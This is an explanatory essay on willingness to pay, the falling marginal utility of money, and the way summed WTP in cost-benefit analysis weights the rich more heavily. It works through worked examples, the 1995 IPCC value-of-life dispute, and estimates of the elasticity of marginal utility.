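# Willingness to Pay, the Marginal Utility of Money and Kaldor-Hicks Efficiency

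## What willingness to pay measures

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most money a person would give up to get something, such as a quieter street, a shorter commute or a pound of tea. Economists use it to measure how much people value things, and governments rely on it in cost-benefit analysis, which judges a policy by the sum of its gains and losses in money. Suppose that 1,000 drivers would each pay up to $50 for a new bypass, and that the people living beside it would together accept $30,000 to put up with the noise. Leaving aside the cost of construction, the gains exceed the losses by $20,000.

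What people will pay for something depends on how much they want it and how much money they have, and an extra dollar usually matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. Economists have argued since the nineteenth century about how much this weakens summed WTP as a guide to welfare. If developers give an AI system a payment-weighted objective, in which each person's wishes count in proportion to what that person pays or would pay, any flaws in summed WTP as a guide to welfare also apply to that objective.

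### Utility and the marginal utility of money

Utility is a number that represents how well off a person is. If a hot meal leaves someone better off than a cold one, the hot meal gets the higher number. Alfred Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (1890), tied utility to desire. He argued that nobody can measure a desire directly, so economists have to measure it by its outward effects, which in most of the cases they study means the price a person will pay to satisfy it.

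WTP primarily measures desire, and it tracks welfare only to the extent that people foresee what they will enjoy. Someone can want to see a play enough to pay $40 for it, then barely enjoy it. Marshall admitted in a footnote that desires and realised satisfactions might differ considerably, since some desires come from impulse or habit and others rest on expectations that are never met. He used price to measure both because he could measure neither directly. His successor at Cambridge, Arthur Pigou, complained in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951) that some economists used "utility" for both without distinguishing them, and he reserved the word for satisfactions.

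Marginal utility is the utility of a little more of something, and it normally falls as a person gets more. Marshall gives the example of a tea drinker who would pay 10 shillings for a single pound of tea a year rather than go without. At 2 shillings a pound, he buys ten pounds and stops, so 2 shillings measures what the tenth pound is worth to him. The marginal utility of money, written λ, is the utility a person gains from one more dollar, and it too normally falls as the person gets more money. Finding $20 means more the day before payday than the day after.

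### Willingness to pay and willingness to accept

Marshall also showed how to add up such marginal offers. Suppose a man would just be induced to buy one pound of tea a year at 20 shillings, a second at 14, a third at 10, and further pounds at 6, 4, 3 and 2. If the shop charges 2 shillings a pound, he buys seven pounds. They are worth at least 59 shillings to him and he pays 14, so he gains at least 45 shillings, which Marshall called consumer's surplus. The shop's takings therefore understate what the tea is worth to its buyers, which is why cost-benefit analysts want WTP and not just market prices.

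Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least money a person would take to put up with a loss or forgo a gain. A tenant might pay at most $200 to stop night-time building work next door but demand at least $500 to agree to it. This gap need not be irrational, because the tenant's income limits how much they can offer but not how much they can demand. Gabriel Lozada (2020), in *Consumer Surplus, the Coase Theorem, and the Lack of a Unique Objectively Efficient Allocation*, remarks that "willingness and ability to pay" would be a more accurate name for WTP.

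The British economist John Hicks gave the two ideas a precise form in the 1930s. The compensating variation is the sum that, once the change has happened, would put a person back at the old level of utility. The equivalent variation is the sum that would do as much for the person as the change itself, if the change did not happen. Write u(m, before) and u(m, after) for a person's utility with income m before and after an improvement. Then:

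- u(m − CV, after) = u(m, before), so the compensating variation (CV) is the person's WTP for the improvement;
- u(m + EV, before) = u(m, after), so the equivalent variation (EV) is the person's WTA to go without it.

When a change makes a person worse off, the compensating variation is instead what they would accept to bear the change, and the equivalent variation is what they would pay to prevent it.

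Lozada's example consumer illustrates the difference. He has $2, buys only cheese and apples, and has a utility equal to the square root of (pounds of cheese × pounds of apples), so he spends half his money on each. Apples cost $1 a pound. When cheese costs $4 a pound, he buys a quarter of a pound of cheese and a pound of apples, and his utility is ½. If cheese falls to $1, he buys a pound of each and his utility is 1. He would pay up to $1 for the price cut, because with his remaining dollar he could buy half a pound of each and still have a utility of ½. But he would want $2 to go without the cut, because at the old price he needs $4 in all (for half a pound of cheese and two pounds of apples) to reach a utility of 1. The traditional measure, the area beside his demand curve between the two prices, gives a third value, about $1.39.

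The three figures differ because the price of cheese changes how much a dollar is worth to him. An extra dollar adds ½ to his utility when cheese is $1 but only ¼ when it is $4, so the same gain of ½ is worth $1 at the new price and $2 at the old one. The figures would agree if λ stayed constant over the payments at stake and did not depend on the price of cheese. Quasi-linear utility guarantees this, but it holds strictly only for a good on which people spend the same amount whatever their income. The usual textbook examples are goods like pencils and salt, and Lozada concludes that such goods are "of no practical interest". Marshall knew that every purchase raises the value of the buyer's remaining money, but he thought the correction would matter in very few practical problems. The exception he gave was bread, since a rise in its price could drain a poor family's budget so badly that the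 family gave up meat and ate more bread than before. His reasoning is sound for tea, which takes a small part of anyone's income, but it does little to justify ignoring the correction for housing or medical care.

### What the measure does well

Within one person's life WTP is a good instrument. For a small change, a person's WTP is roughly the gain in utility divided by λ:

WTP ≈ ΔU / λ

At any one moment a person has a single λ, so it cancels out when that person compares two things. As Marshall observed, the prices someone is just willing to pay for two commodities are in the same ratio as their utilities to that person. If a student would pay $30 for a concert and $10 for a film, she expects to gain about three times as much from the concert, whereas a vote would show only that she prefers it.

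WTP also puts unlike things on one scale. A town council choosing between street lamps and a bus shelter has no natural unit for comparing them, but it can compare them in money. Marshall compared money's role in economics to that of the fine balance in chemistry. Money spent on one thing cannot be spent on another, so asking people how much they would pay for something makes them face a trade-off that asking whether they would like it does not. The man who pays 20 shillings for his first pound of tea shows that he expects at least as much benefit from it as from anything else those 20 shillings would buy. If he is asked whether he favours cheaper tea, cleaner rivers and better roads, he can say yes to all three without giving anything up.

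### The poor man's pound

None of this automatically applies to comparisons between two people. Marshall gives the example of two clerks, one earning £100 a year and the other £300, who can each pay twopence for a ride to avoid walking in the rain. The poorer clerk will put up with heavier rain before he pays. If he rides twenty times a year and the richer clerk a hundred times, the last ride is worth exactly twopence to each, but it benefits the poorer clerk more because twopence is worth more to him. Marshall concluded that price measures marginal utility to each buyer individually, but not marginal utility in general.

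He wrote that a pound's worth of satisfaction to an ordinary poor man is "a much greater ..." than a pound's worth to an ordinary rich one. This difference hardly matters when comparing tea with salt, since all classes buy both, but correcting for it when comparing either with champagne or pineapples "would change the whole character of the estimate".

Marshall still went on using money totals. He argued that by far the greater number of the events economists study affect all classes in about equal proportions, so equal sums of money usually represent roughly equal amounts of happiness. He offered no figures for this claim, though his use of money totals depends on it. The claim is believable for a change in the price of tea in London, but it fails wherever the gains go to one income group and the losses to another, as when a road for well-paid commuters runs through a poor district. Governments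 commission cost-benefit analyses of such projects.

Pigou drew the conclusion for policy. Any transfer of income from a relatively rich man to a relatively poor man "of similar temperament", he argued in *The Economics of Welfare*, satisfies more intense wants at the expense of less intense ones and so increases total satisfaction, provided that it does not shrink the national income. A footnote gives the reasoning in symbols. Let A be the average income of n people, let a₁, a₂ and so on be the amounts by which their incomes differ from it, and let f(x) be the satisfaction that anyone gets from an income of x. Total satisfaction is then

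n·f(A) + (a₁ + a₂ + …)·f′(A) + ½(a₁² + a₂² + …)·f″(A) + …

The deviations from an average sum to zero, so the second term vanishes. Because extra income brings less and less satisfaction, f″ is negative, and the third term reduces satisfaction more when incomes are more spread out. If the remaining terms are small, a more equal distribution of the same total gives more satisfaction. Pigou called this result probable, not certain, because he knew nothing about the signs of the later terms.

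This argument depends on using the same function f for everybody, which is what "similar temperament" means. Pigou conceded that if the rich and the poor were two races with different mental constitutions, and the rich could draw more satisfaction from any given income, the case for transfers would become seriously doubtful. A milder objection was that upbringing had fitted the rich to use money well and that the poor would waste a sudden windfall. Pigou allowed that this could happen at first, but he replied that tastes adapt and that a higher income develops the capacity to enjoy it if it lasts, above all if it lasts long enough for a new generation to grow up with it. He also thought that transfers would hurt the rich less than the falling utility of income alone suggests, because much of their satisfaction comes from being richer than other people, and that satisfaction survives if all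 the rich lose income together.

### Robbins's objection

The economist Lionel Robbins attacked this reasoning in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). He accepted that each person ranks the uses of their own income, but he thought economists were wrong to go from there to comparing two people's satisfactions. To explain why someone buys a loaf for sixpence, an economist needs to know that the buyer prefers the loaf to whatever else sixpence would buy and that the baker prefers the sixpence to the loaf, but not whether the buyer enjoys the bread more than the baker enjoys the money.

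Robbins argued that no economist could find out how one person's satisfaction compares with another's. If two observers disagree about whether a man prefers one good to another, they can ask him or watch what he does. But if they disagree about whether he gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than his neighbour gets from £2,000, asking both men would not settle it, and a test of their blood "would be a test of blood, not satisfaction". Robbins imagined a visitor from another civilisation who insisted that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower one. Westerners might find the claim hateful, but they could not show it to be false. Pigou had conceded a very similar case. He and Robbins agreed that the argument for transfers must assume people have roughly equal capacities for satisfaction, but they disagreed about whether an economist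 could assert this as a fact.

Robbins did not rule out such comparisons altogether, though readers have often thought he did. He called the assumption of equal capacity a convention, thought it convenient, and firmly believed that modern societies run on any other assumption were unstable. In his 1938 comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he described the practical implications of his disagreement with his critics as very slender. He objected to presenting a moral choice as a scientific finding.

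Robbins's objection also gives no support to summing money without weights. He wrote that "exactly the same type of stricture" applies to any attempt to treat the market's equilibrium as economically justified, because the theory of equilibrium "does not by itself provide any ethical sanctions". An analyst who counts a rich man's pound and a poor man's pound equally, and calls the total a measure of welfare, is also comparing the two men's welfare, as Pigou did.

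### The search for a test without comparisons

Many economists nonetheless accepted that their science should do without such comparisons, but they still wanted to give advice. Andrea Scarantino recounts in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science* that the New Welfare Economics of 1939 was an attempt to remove the comparisons Robbins had singled out.

The safest criterion available was the Pareto improvement (named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto), a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. An analyst can recognise one without comparing one person's welfare with another's. But very few policies qualify, because almost any road, tariff or tax leaves somebody worse off. The bypass at the start of this section doesn't qualify if the residents get the noise without compensation.

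A Kaldor-Hicks improvement is a change whose gainers could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay compensation. It is named after Hicks and the economist Nicholas Kaldor. Any rule that approves a change because compensation would be possible is called a compensation test. The bypass qualifies because the drivers could pay the residents the $30,000 and still be $20,000 ahead. If they did pay, the bypass would also be a Pareto improvement. It remains a Kaldor-Hicks improvement even if they keep the money and the residents lose. Cost-benefit analysis is the usual way to apply the test. It compares the gainers' WTP with, at least in principle, the losers' WTA.

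Other economists explicitly reintroduced comparisons of utility between people, using a social welfare function, a rule that turns everyone's utilities into one ranking of outcomes. The simplest rule adds up the utilities, as Pigou did. Another ranks outcomes by how the worst-off person fares. Unlike the compensation test, both rules require the analyst to know who the drivers and the residents are and how much money they already have.

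## Why adding up willingness to pay favours the rich

The bypass passes the compensation test because the drivers would pay $50,000 in all and the residents would accept $30,000. But suppose that each driver earns $200,000 a year and each resident $20,000, and that an extra dollar is worth ten times as much to a resident as to a driver. If the drivers don't compensate the residents, the residents' loss of $30,000 hurts them as much as a loss of $300,000 would hurt the drivers, who gain $50,000. The bypass then does six times as much harm as good, although it produces a net gain of $20,000 in money terms.

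### The weights inside the total

For a small change, person i's WTP is roughly ΔU_i / λ_i. Adding this up over everyone the change affects gives

Σ WTP_i ≈ Σ (1/λ_i) × ΔU_i

Summed WTP is a sum of utility gains in which each person's gain has a weight of 1/λ_i, where λ_i is that person's marginal utility of money. Losers enter the sum with a minus sign, using their willingness to accept (WTA) instead of WTP. Because λ is lower for the rich, their weight is higher. An analyst who adds up dollars without looking at anyone's income still applies these weights, because income already affects how much each person is willing to pay.

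The size of the weights depends on how fast λ falls as income rises. Economists usually assume that λ = y^(−η), where y is income and η is the elasticity of marginal utility, the percentage by which λ falls when income rises by one per cent. Acland and Greenberg (2023), in *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs*, know of no work on distributional weighting that uses a different form. Under this assumption the weights of two people stand in the ratio

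(1/λ_i) / (1/λ_j) = (y_i / y_j)^η

If a rich person earns $200,000 and a poor person earns $20,000, adding up willingness to pay counts the rich person's utility 10 times as much as the poor person's if η is 1, about 25 times if η is 1.4, and 100 times if η is 2.

Some economists find the largest of these ratios hard to believe. Acland and Greenberg cite Banzhaf, who pointed out that at η = 2, correcting for the diminishing marginal utility of money would give someone on $10,000 a year 100 times the weight of someone on $100,000. They reply that an extra $100 a month might let the poorer person eat three meals a day instead of two, while the richer person would probably spend it on one nice evening out. Anyone who still finds 100 to 1 absurd has a reason to think that η is below 2, but leaving the dollars unweighted would be correct only if η were zero.

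### How the smaller gain wins

The approximation holds for small payments, but λ rises as a person spends, so large payments need an exact calculation. Suppose that a clinic has one place left on a course of treatment and that two people want it. Each has a utility of ln(y) without the place and ln(y) + b with it, where ln is the natural logarithm, so that η is 1. The most that either would pay leaves them exactly as well off as before:

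ln(y − WTP) + b = ln(y), so WTP = y(1 − e^(−b))

The rich person has $200,000 and would gain b = 0.05 from the treatment. The poor person has $20,000 and would gain five times as much, b = 0.25.

| | Income | Utility gain (b) | WTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich person | $200,000 | 0.05 | about $9,754 |
| Poor person | $20,000 | 0.25 | about $4,424 |

The rich person outbids the poor person by more than two to one. To win, the poor person would need a gain of about 0.67, over thirteen times the rich person's. The small-change formula gives too low a figure, ten times, because a bid of nearly $10,000 would take half of the poor person's income, and each dollar matters more as the bid rises. If the rich person's gain were above about 0.105, the rich person would bid more than $20,000, the poor person's entire income. No gain would then be large enough for the poor person to win without borrowing.

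The same thing happens when a policy helps one person and harms another. Acland and Greenberg imagine a policy that is worth $100 to a corporate attorney and costs a custodial worker $90. The net benefit is $10, but total utility falls if a dollar is worth even 12 per cent more to the custodian than to the attorney. If the attorney earns $200,000, the custodian earns $20,000 and η is 1, the custodian's loss in utility is nine times the attorney's gain. Some economists call the unweighted total a "rough and ready" proxy for welfare. Acland and Greenberg answer that a proxy with a systematic bias against one group is unacceptable, and that the errors do not cancel out over many policies. They compare two policies with the same gain and the same loss in utility, one of which benefits the rich at the expense of the poor while the other does the reverse. The unweighted total always ranks the policy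 that benefits the rich higher. For example, with the incomes above and η = 1, if the gain is 0.02 and the loss is 0.01, the policy that helps the rich person has a net benefit of about $3,800, and the policy that helps the poor person has a net loss of about $1,600.

### When the bias is small

How far the total misleads depends on whether the people with the largest utility gains are also the people with the most money. For a change that affects n people,

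Σ WTP_i ≈ n × [mean(ΔU) × mean(1/λ) + cov(ΔU, 1/λ)]

The first term in the brackets is the average utility gain multiplied by a positive constant, so it has the same sign as that gain. The bias comes from the covariance, which is positive when the gains go mainly to the rich and negative when they go mainly to the poor.

If everyone has a similar income, 1/λ hardly varies and the covariance is close to zero. Between incomes of $50,000 and $60,000, the weights differ by only about 29 per cent at η = 1.4, so the richer person can outbid the poorer one despite gaining less only when their gains are fairly close. A parish whose residents have similar incomes can use WTP with little worry to decide how to spend money on them.

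The covariance is also zero when utility gains and losses are unrelated to income, however unequal incomes are. Marshall relied on something like this when he argued that most economic events affect all classes in about equal proportions. If a change in postal collection times suits some households and annoys others regardless of income, total willingness to pay will have the same sign as the total change in utility, even though it gives rich households more weight.

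Sometimes the rich value a good so much less that the weights don't change who wins. Suppose a bus service would give the poor person a utility gain of 0.05 and the rich person, who drives, a gain of 0.002. Under logarithmic utility, their offers are about $975 and $400. The poor person still wins, but a gain 25 times as large produces an offer less than two and a half times as large. If the rich person had even a fairly minor alternative use for the bus lane, the result could easily change.

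Analysts also remove some of the bias when they apply one population-average value to everybody instead of measuring each person's WTP. Ferranna, Hammitt and Robinson note in *From Benefit–Cost Analysis to Social Welfare* that analysts often do this for lack of data, so a given benefit counts the same whether a rich or a poor person receives it. This makes ordinary practice fairer to the poor than the theory behind it. But an average removes the bias only from the item it covers. If a safety rule raises prices for poor households, each extra dollar they pay still counts the same as a dollar paid by a rich household.

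### What the income elasticity of WTP reveals

Richer people usually offer more for the same thing, and economists can measure how much more. The income elasticity of WTP is the percentage by which WTP rises when income rises by one per cent. Because WTP is roughly ΔU/λ and λ = y^(−η), it has two parts:

income elasticity of WTP = income elasticity of ΔU + η

Suppose a survey of WTP for cleaner air finds an income elasticity of 1, so that households with ten times the income offer ten times as much. If η is 1, rich and poor households gain equally from cleaner air. If η is 1.5, the rich gain less than the poor, and if η is 0.5, the rich gain more. The survey results fit all three cases because they measure only the sum of η and the income elasticity of the utility gain.

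However precisely economists measure the income elasticity of WTP, it cannot show whether the rich benefit more from a good than the poor do. If an analyst doubles every utility number for everyone who earns $200,000, both ΔU and λ double for those people, so their WTP for every good and all their choices stay the same. The analyst could use a different multiplier at every income level without contradicting any data on what people pay.

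The income elasticity of WTP shows how much more the offers of the rich count in a particular total. Combined with a separate estimate of η, it also shows how utility gains vary with income. If the elasticity is 0.6 and η is 1.4, the utility gain falls by about 0.8 per cent for each one per cent rise in income. Someone on $200,000 would then offer about four times as much as someone on $20,000 but gain about a sixth as much utility. At this elasticity, the poor offer a larger share of their income than the rich do, but the offers of the rich still count for more because the total adds up dollars.

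### Misstating welfare and being unfair

Critics of summed WTP often complain both that the total misstates welfare, so it can be positive when people are worse off overall, and that it is unfair to the poor. Acland and Greenberg insist on separating these complaints. They would use weights to correct for the falling value of money as people get richer, because they see ignoring it as a technical fault in measuring welfare. They would not add further weights to express a special concern for the poor, because they think elected decision makers should make that judgement.

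People can hold either view without the other. A utilitarian who cares only about total utility would correct the sum for the attorney and the custodian and then have no complaint, even if the resulting policy widened the gap between them. Someone else might object to a hospital selling its only donor kidney to the highest bidder, even if that bidder would benefit most, because they think money should not decide who gets a kidney.

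The complaint that summed WTP misstates total welfare depends on comparing utilities between people. In the clinic example, the claim that the poor person would gain five times as much assumes that 0.05 and 0.25 are on the same scale. Suppose instead that the rich person's utility is 10 × ln(y) and the treatment gives them a gain of 0.5. They still offer about $9,754, but they now gain twice as much as the poor person, so the treatment has gone to the right patient. The bids are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to tell which case is true. Without a common scale, total welfare is undefined and the complaint has no meaning.

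Acland and Greenberg accept this and try to make the assumption as weak as they can. They describe two anglers with the same income, preferences and WTP for a fishing trip, one of whom enjoys it more because he is easier to please. Measuring their WTP would not reveal the difference. But they argue that policy analysis only needs to compare groups, and that if easily pleased people are equally common among the rich and the poor, the differences average out within each group. They know of no evidence against this assumption, but they concede that there can't be any, because a test would need a measure of welfare that is comparable between people, and nobody has one.

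Their argument deals well with differences of temperament between individuals. It does not answer Robbins's imaginary visitor, who claimed that his whole caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income, because that is a claim about groups. It still seems natural to start by assuming that income groups have the same capacity for enjoyment, since losing a well-paid job does not obviously reduce a person's capacity for it. As Acland and Greenberg point out, anyone who rejects this assumption can still read cost-benefit analysis purely as a compensation test, but then the analysis no longer attempts to measure total welfare.

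The fairness complaint needs comparable utilities only under some ideas of fairness. An analyst who wants to give priority to people with low well-being has to identify them, which Ferranna and colleagues say requires a measure of well-being that is comparable between people. But a public body can follow a rule that it must treat every citizen's death as equally bad without such a measure.

### The dispute over the value of life in 1995

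Both complaints came up in 1995, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, was preparing its second major report. One chapter estimated the cost of the damage from global warming, including deaths, which it valued using the value of a statistical life (VSL). The VSL is the total amount people would pay for small cuts in their risk of death that add up to one expected death avoided. *The Use of Average Damages*, part of the IPCC's third report, gives an example. If each of 100,000 people would pay $10 to cut their risk of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $1 million to prevent one expected death, so the VSL is $1 million.

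People in poor countries have less money to offer, so their VSL is lower. The journalist Fred Pearce (1995) reported in *Global row over value of human life* that the chapter's values ranged from $1.5 million in the richest countries to $100,000 in poorer developing ones. If V is the utility a person would lose by dying, the VSL is roughly V/λ. At η = 1, a fifteenfold difference in income would produce this gap even if V were the same everywhere, so the lower figure does not show that people in poor countries get less out of being alive.

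India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, called the calculations "absurd and discriminatory" in a letter to ministers around the world. At a meeting in Geneva in late July, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries vetoed the chapter's summary. They wanted a single value for every life, preferably the higher one. Under IPCC rules the summary had to reflect the chapter, which its authors would not change.

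David Pearce, an economist at University College London and one of those authors, told *New Scientist* that the dispute was one of "scientific correctness versus political correctness". He accepted that a common value might be legitimate, but said that the IPCC had not asked his team to use one. He also argued that averaging the values would hardly change the study's overall conclusions, and that there was no scientific basis for valuing every life at the higher level. He answered the charge that the chapter justified doing nothing about climate change by saying that it contained plenty to justify action and that he had often called for action himself.

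Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a London pressure group, had made that charge. He said the chapter put the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5 to 2 per cent of gross world product, while preventing the doubling would cost more than 2 per cent. He also found a fault that David Pearce could not dismiss as political. The chapter's WTP estimates assumed poor countries would stay poor, while other IPCC work assumed they would grow richer. If they grew richer, their people would be willing to pay more to avoid the risk of death.

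In September 1995, Meyer and Cooper set out the critics' case in *A Recalculation of the Social Costs of Climate Change*. They argued that because climate change imposes losses, damage should be valued by the compensation victims would accept, which their incomes do not limit. They valued every life at $1.5 million and objected to other gaps between rich and poor countries in the estimates, such as valuing a hectare of wetland in China at a tenth of one in a rich country. Their own estimate of damage in 2050 was between 12 and 130 per cent of gross world product. Valuing lives equally only partly explains why this was higher than the estimates they criticised, because they also allowed for greater warming and added deaths from malaria and malnutrition, among other changes.

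Switching from WTP to WTA helps their case less than they thought. WTA is also roughly ΔU/λ for a small change, so a poor person will usually accept less money than a rich one for the same small risk. In the clinic example, the rich person would still want more to give up the treatment, about $10,254 compared with the poor person's $5,681. The real support for a single value is their ethical argument that an analysis should not differentiate lives by nationality, race or gender. A submission by the Global Commons Institute adds that developing countries had not caused the problem. Both arguments are about fairness and would hold even if nobody could compare utilities.

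The deadlock ended in October, when the working group approved a new summary in Montreal. That December, a British minister told Parliament that the summary already reflected reservations about unequal life values (Hansard, 1995). The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* states that there is "no consensus about how to value statistical lives" or how to add them up across countries. It also acknowledges that, if income differences are taken as given, the same increase in deaths in two countries would get very different weights in the global total. But its damage estimates were still based on studies that used unequal values.

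The summary describes two ways of equalising the values. A single global average could leave total damage unchanged but would markedly raise the developing countries' share of it, and using the rich-country value everywhere would raise the total several times over. A simple case shows why. Suppose that warming kills one person in a rich country and nine in poor ones:

| Value per death | Total damage | Poor countries' share |
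|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million in the rich country, $100,000 in the poor ones | $2.4 million | 37.5% |
| $240,000 for everyone (the average over the ten deaths) | $2.4 million | 90% |
| $1.5 million for everyone | $15 million | 90% |

David Pearce was right that averaging need not change the total, although it changes the picture of who suffers. His claim that the higher value had no scientific basis is less convincing as a defence of the chapter. Suppose that a death causes the same loss of utility, V, everywhere and that rich countries pay to cut emissions. To compare the deaths with the cost, an analyst has to convert V into dollars using the λ of whoever pays. Dividing V by the rich countries' λ gives $1.5 million per death, wherever the victim lives. If poor countries paid for the cuts, the same reasoning would give $100,000. This argument for the higher value assumes that utility can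 be compared between people, which no scientific measurement can establish. But adding deaths valued at $1.5 million to deaths valued at $100,000, and presenting the total as the harm to humanity, requires the same assumption.

The unequal values are much easier to defend inside a single poor country deciding how to spend its own money. If its people would rather spend their next million dollars on food and schools than on preventing one expected death, using a foreign value of $1.5 million would lead the country to buy safety they want less. The same people pay and benefit, so λ largely cancels out. In the climate case, however, many of the people who would save money by not cutting emissions live in rich countries, while many of those who would die live in poor ones.

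The IPCC's third report noted that many analysts thought it unacceptable to value lives differently in different countries when the international community decides a policy together, and instead applied an average value to every country. Global Dashboard's later commentary, *How much is a life worth?*, claims that experts on cutting emissions left the cost of climate damage out of their later analyses because they remembered the dispute so well, though this is only one commentator's account.

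## Measuring how the value of money falls with income

The size of the bias in summed WTP depends on η, the elasticity of marginal utility, which nobody can observe directly. Economists estimate it from people's choices, from tax schedules and from surveys, and each method needs an assumption linking what they observe to how well off people are. Most also assume that η is the same at every income, so that the utility of income y is y^(1−η)/(1−η), or ln(y) when η is 1.

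### Choices under risk

If money matters less to people as they get richer, they lose more utility from a fall in income than they gain from an equal rise, so they will pay to avoid risk. Suppose someone has an even chance of earning $40,000 or $60,000 and maximizes expected utility, which here is the average of the utilities of the two outcomes. They would accept as little as about $48,990 for certain if η is 1, or $48,000 if η is 2. Economists can therefore estimate η from how much income people give up for certainty.

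In *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, Groom and Maddison (2018) estimated η from British insurance data. In the model they used, people insure a share of their wealth equal to 1 − L/η, where L is the insurers' mark-up over the claims they pay. If the mark-up is 50 per cent and people insure three quarters of their wealth, η is 2. They could not observe how much people insured, so they used total claims and assumed that the chance of a loss stayed constant. Their estimate was 2.19.

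The model also assumes that buyers know their chance of making a claim. Someone who overestimates the risk of burglary will buy more insurance and appear to have a higher η than they really have. Estimates from risky choices vary widely. *The Marginal Utility of Income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2007) cites a study of game shows whose contestants were almost indifferent to risk, and a study of insurance purchases that implied an η above 10.

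Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, thinks the whole approach is logically flawed. Suppose someone chooses between gambles as if their utility were ln(y). They might benefit equally from every dollar but dislike uncertainty. Replacing their expected utility, U, with e^U leaves the ranking of gambles the same, but makes the utility of a certain income of y equal to y. The same choices therefore fit both an η of 1 and an η of 0.

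The philosopher John Broome and the legal scholar Matthew Adler avoid this problem by assuming that people are neutral towards risks to their well-being, so that any caution about risking money must come from its falling value. The assumption is a reasonable way to define a scale of well-being, but people's choices can't show whether it is true.

### Saving and working hours

Saving offers similar evidence. If λ falls quickly as people spend more, they will want to spend about the same amount every year, and few will cut back now to spend more later when the interest rate rises. In the standard model, a rise of one percentage point in the interest rate raises consumption growth by 1/η points. Groom and Maddison applied this to quarterly British spending from 1975 to 2011, leaving out durable goods such as cars. Consumption growth rose by about 0.63 points for each point on the real interest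 rate, which gave an η of 1.58 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.18 to 1.99).

This method assumes that households plan rationally and can borrow and save freely, but a family that can't get a loan can't bring its spending forward. The method also divides by the measured response, so a response close to zero produces a huge η and a slightly negative one produces a negative η. Acland and Greenberg (2023), in *The Elasticity of Marginal Utility of Income for Distributional Weighting*, collected almost 1,700 estimates of this kind, of which 14 per cent were negative and 26 per cent were above 5. Hammitt's objection applies here too, because people might like steady spending for its own sake.

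Working hours can also provide an estimate. Suppose that a worker lives entirely on wages and is free to choose how many hours, h, to work at an hourly wage of w. They will keep working until the utility of another hour's pay equals the burden of another hour's work:

w × (wh)^(−η) = burden of the last hour

If η is 1, w cancels out, so a pay rise leaves hours unchanged. If η is above 1, the worker cuts their hours after a pay rise, because extra money matters much less to them. If η is below 1, they work longer. Economists can therefore estimate η from how hours respond to lasting changes in pay.

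The estimate will be wrong if employers fix workers' hours, or if free time makes spending more enjoyable, as it does for someone who likes to travel. Hammitt's problem also applies, because a worker whose utility is ln(c) − b(h), where c is consumption and b(h) is the burden of working, makes the same choices as one whose utility is c × e^(−b(h)). At any given number of hours, an extra dollar adds the same utility for the second worker however much they already consume. Neither Groom and Maddison nor Acland and Greenberg include labour supply in their averages.

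### Income taxes and questions about inequality

Tax schedules may show what a society thinks money is worth at different incomes. The usual assumption, which goes back to John Stuart Mill, is that governments set income tax so that every taxpayer gives up the same amount of utility. This implies that

η = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate)

An average tax rate of 20 per cent and a marginal rate of 30 per cent imply an η of about 1.6, while a flat tax implies 1.

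Groom and Maddison used 134 observations of earnings bands from the British tax years 2000–01 to 2009–10. They estimated η at 1.52 when they weighted each band by its number of taxpayers, and at 1.27 without weights. They also calculated η for a person on average production wages in each year from 1948 to 2007, and it averaged 1.45.

Testing whether governments aim for equal sacrifice requires already knowing the utility function. If a government instead wanted to minimise total sacrifice, and taxes did not discourage work, it would take all its revenue from the people with the highest incomes, whether η was 0.5 or 3. We could therefore learn almost nothing about η from its tax schedule. Real governments also worry about work incentives and interest groups. Hammitt adds that a government may give priority to people who are badly off. Its tax schedule would then reflect both this priority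 and the falling value of money.

Researchers can also ask people about inequality directly. For example, they can ask how much of a dollar taken from one person must reach someone with half the income for respondents to approve of the transfer. If respondents care only about total utility, a minimum of 50 cents implies an η of 1, and a minimum of 25 cents implies an η of 2. But people who think the poor deserve priority will tolerate larger losses, so their answers will make η look too high.

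Groom and Maddison report a 2009 survey by Atkinson and colleagues, which asked an informal sample about inequality, risk and time. The median answers implied an η of 2 to 3 for inequality, 3 to 5 for risk and 8.8 for time. If all these questions measured how quickly the value of money falls with income, the answers should have been much closer together. Drupp and colleagues surveyed about 200 experts on discounting, whose estimates of η had a mean of 1.3 and a median of 1. Acland and Greenberg doubt that even experts could guess η without relying on earlier studies, so this survey adds little independent evidence.

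### Life-satisfaction surveys

Surveys of happiness and life satisfaction ask people about their well-being, so researchers don't have to infer it from choices. Layard and colleagues used six of these surveys, with about 212,000 responses from more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. Most asked people to rate their happiness or satisfaction on a numerical scale, such as 0 to 10. The researchers kept people aged 30 to 55, because their current income is a good guide to their usual income, and left out those whose incomes were unusually high or low for people like them. They then estimated the η that best explained how reported happiness varied with household income, after allowing for age, sex, education, marital status and employment.

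The six estimates ranged from 1.19 to 1.34. The combined estimate was 1.26, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.16 to 1.37. Estimates barely differed between men and women or between younger and older respondents. These results are far more consistent than the evidence from risky choices.

When Layard and colleagues plotted happiness against the logarithm of income, the points lay close to a straight line. If utility equals a + b × ln(y), an extra dollar adds b/y, so η is 1. But this holds only if people's reports match their true well-being. Suppose that reported happiness, h, is exactly b × ln(y). Then:

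- If true well-being is h, η is 1.
- If true well-being is e^(h/b), it equals y, so η is 0. Each step up the happiness scale stands for a larger gain than the step below it.
- If true well-being is −e^(−h/b), it equals −1/y, so η is 2. Each step up stands for a smaller gain.

All three cases produce the same straight line on the graph. The first case is correct only if the step from 4 to 5 means as much as the step from 8 to 9.

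Rich and poor people must also use the scale in the same way. Suppose a lawyer expects more from life than a cleaner does, so she rates her life 7 when the cleaner would rate the same life 9. The survey then understates how much better off the lawyer is. If the same percentage increase in income raises people's standards more at high incomes than at low ones, the true η is lower than the straight line suggests.

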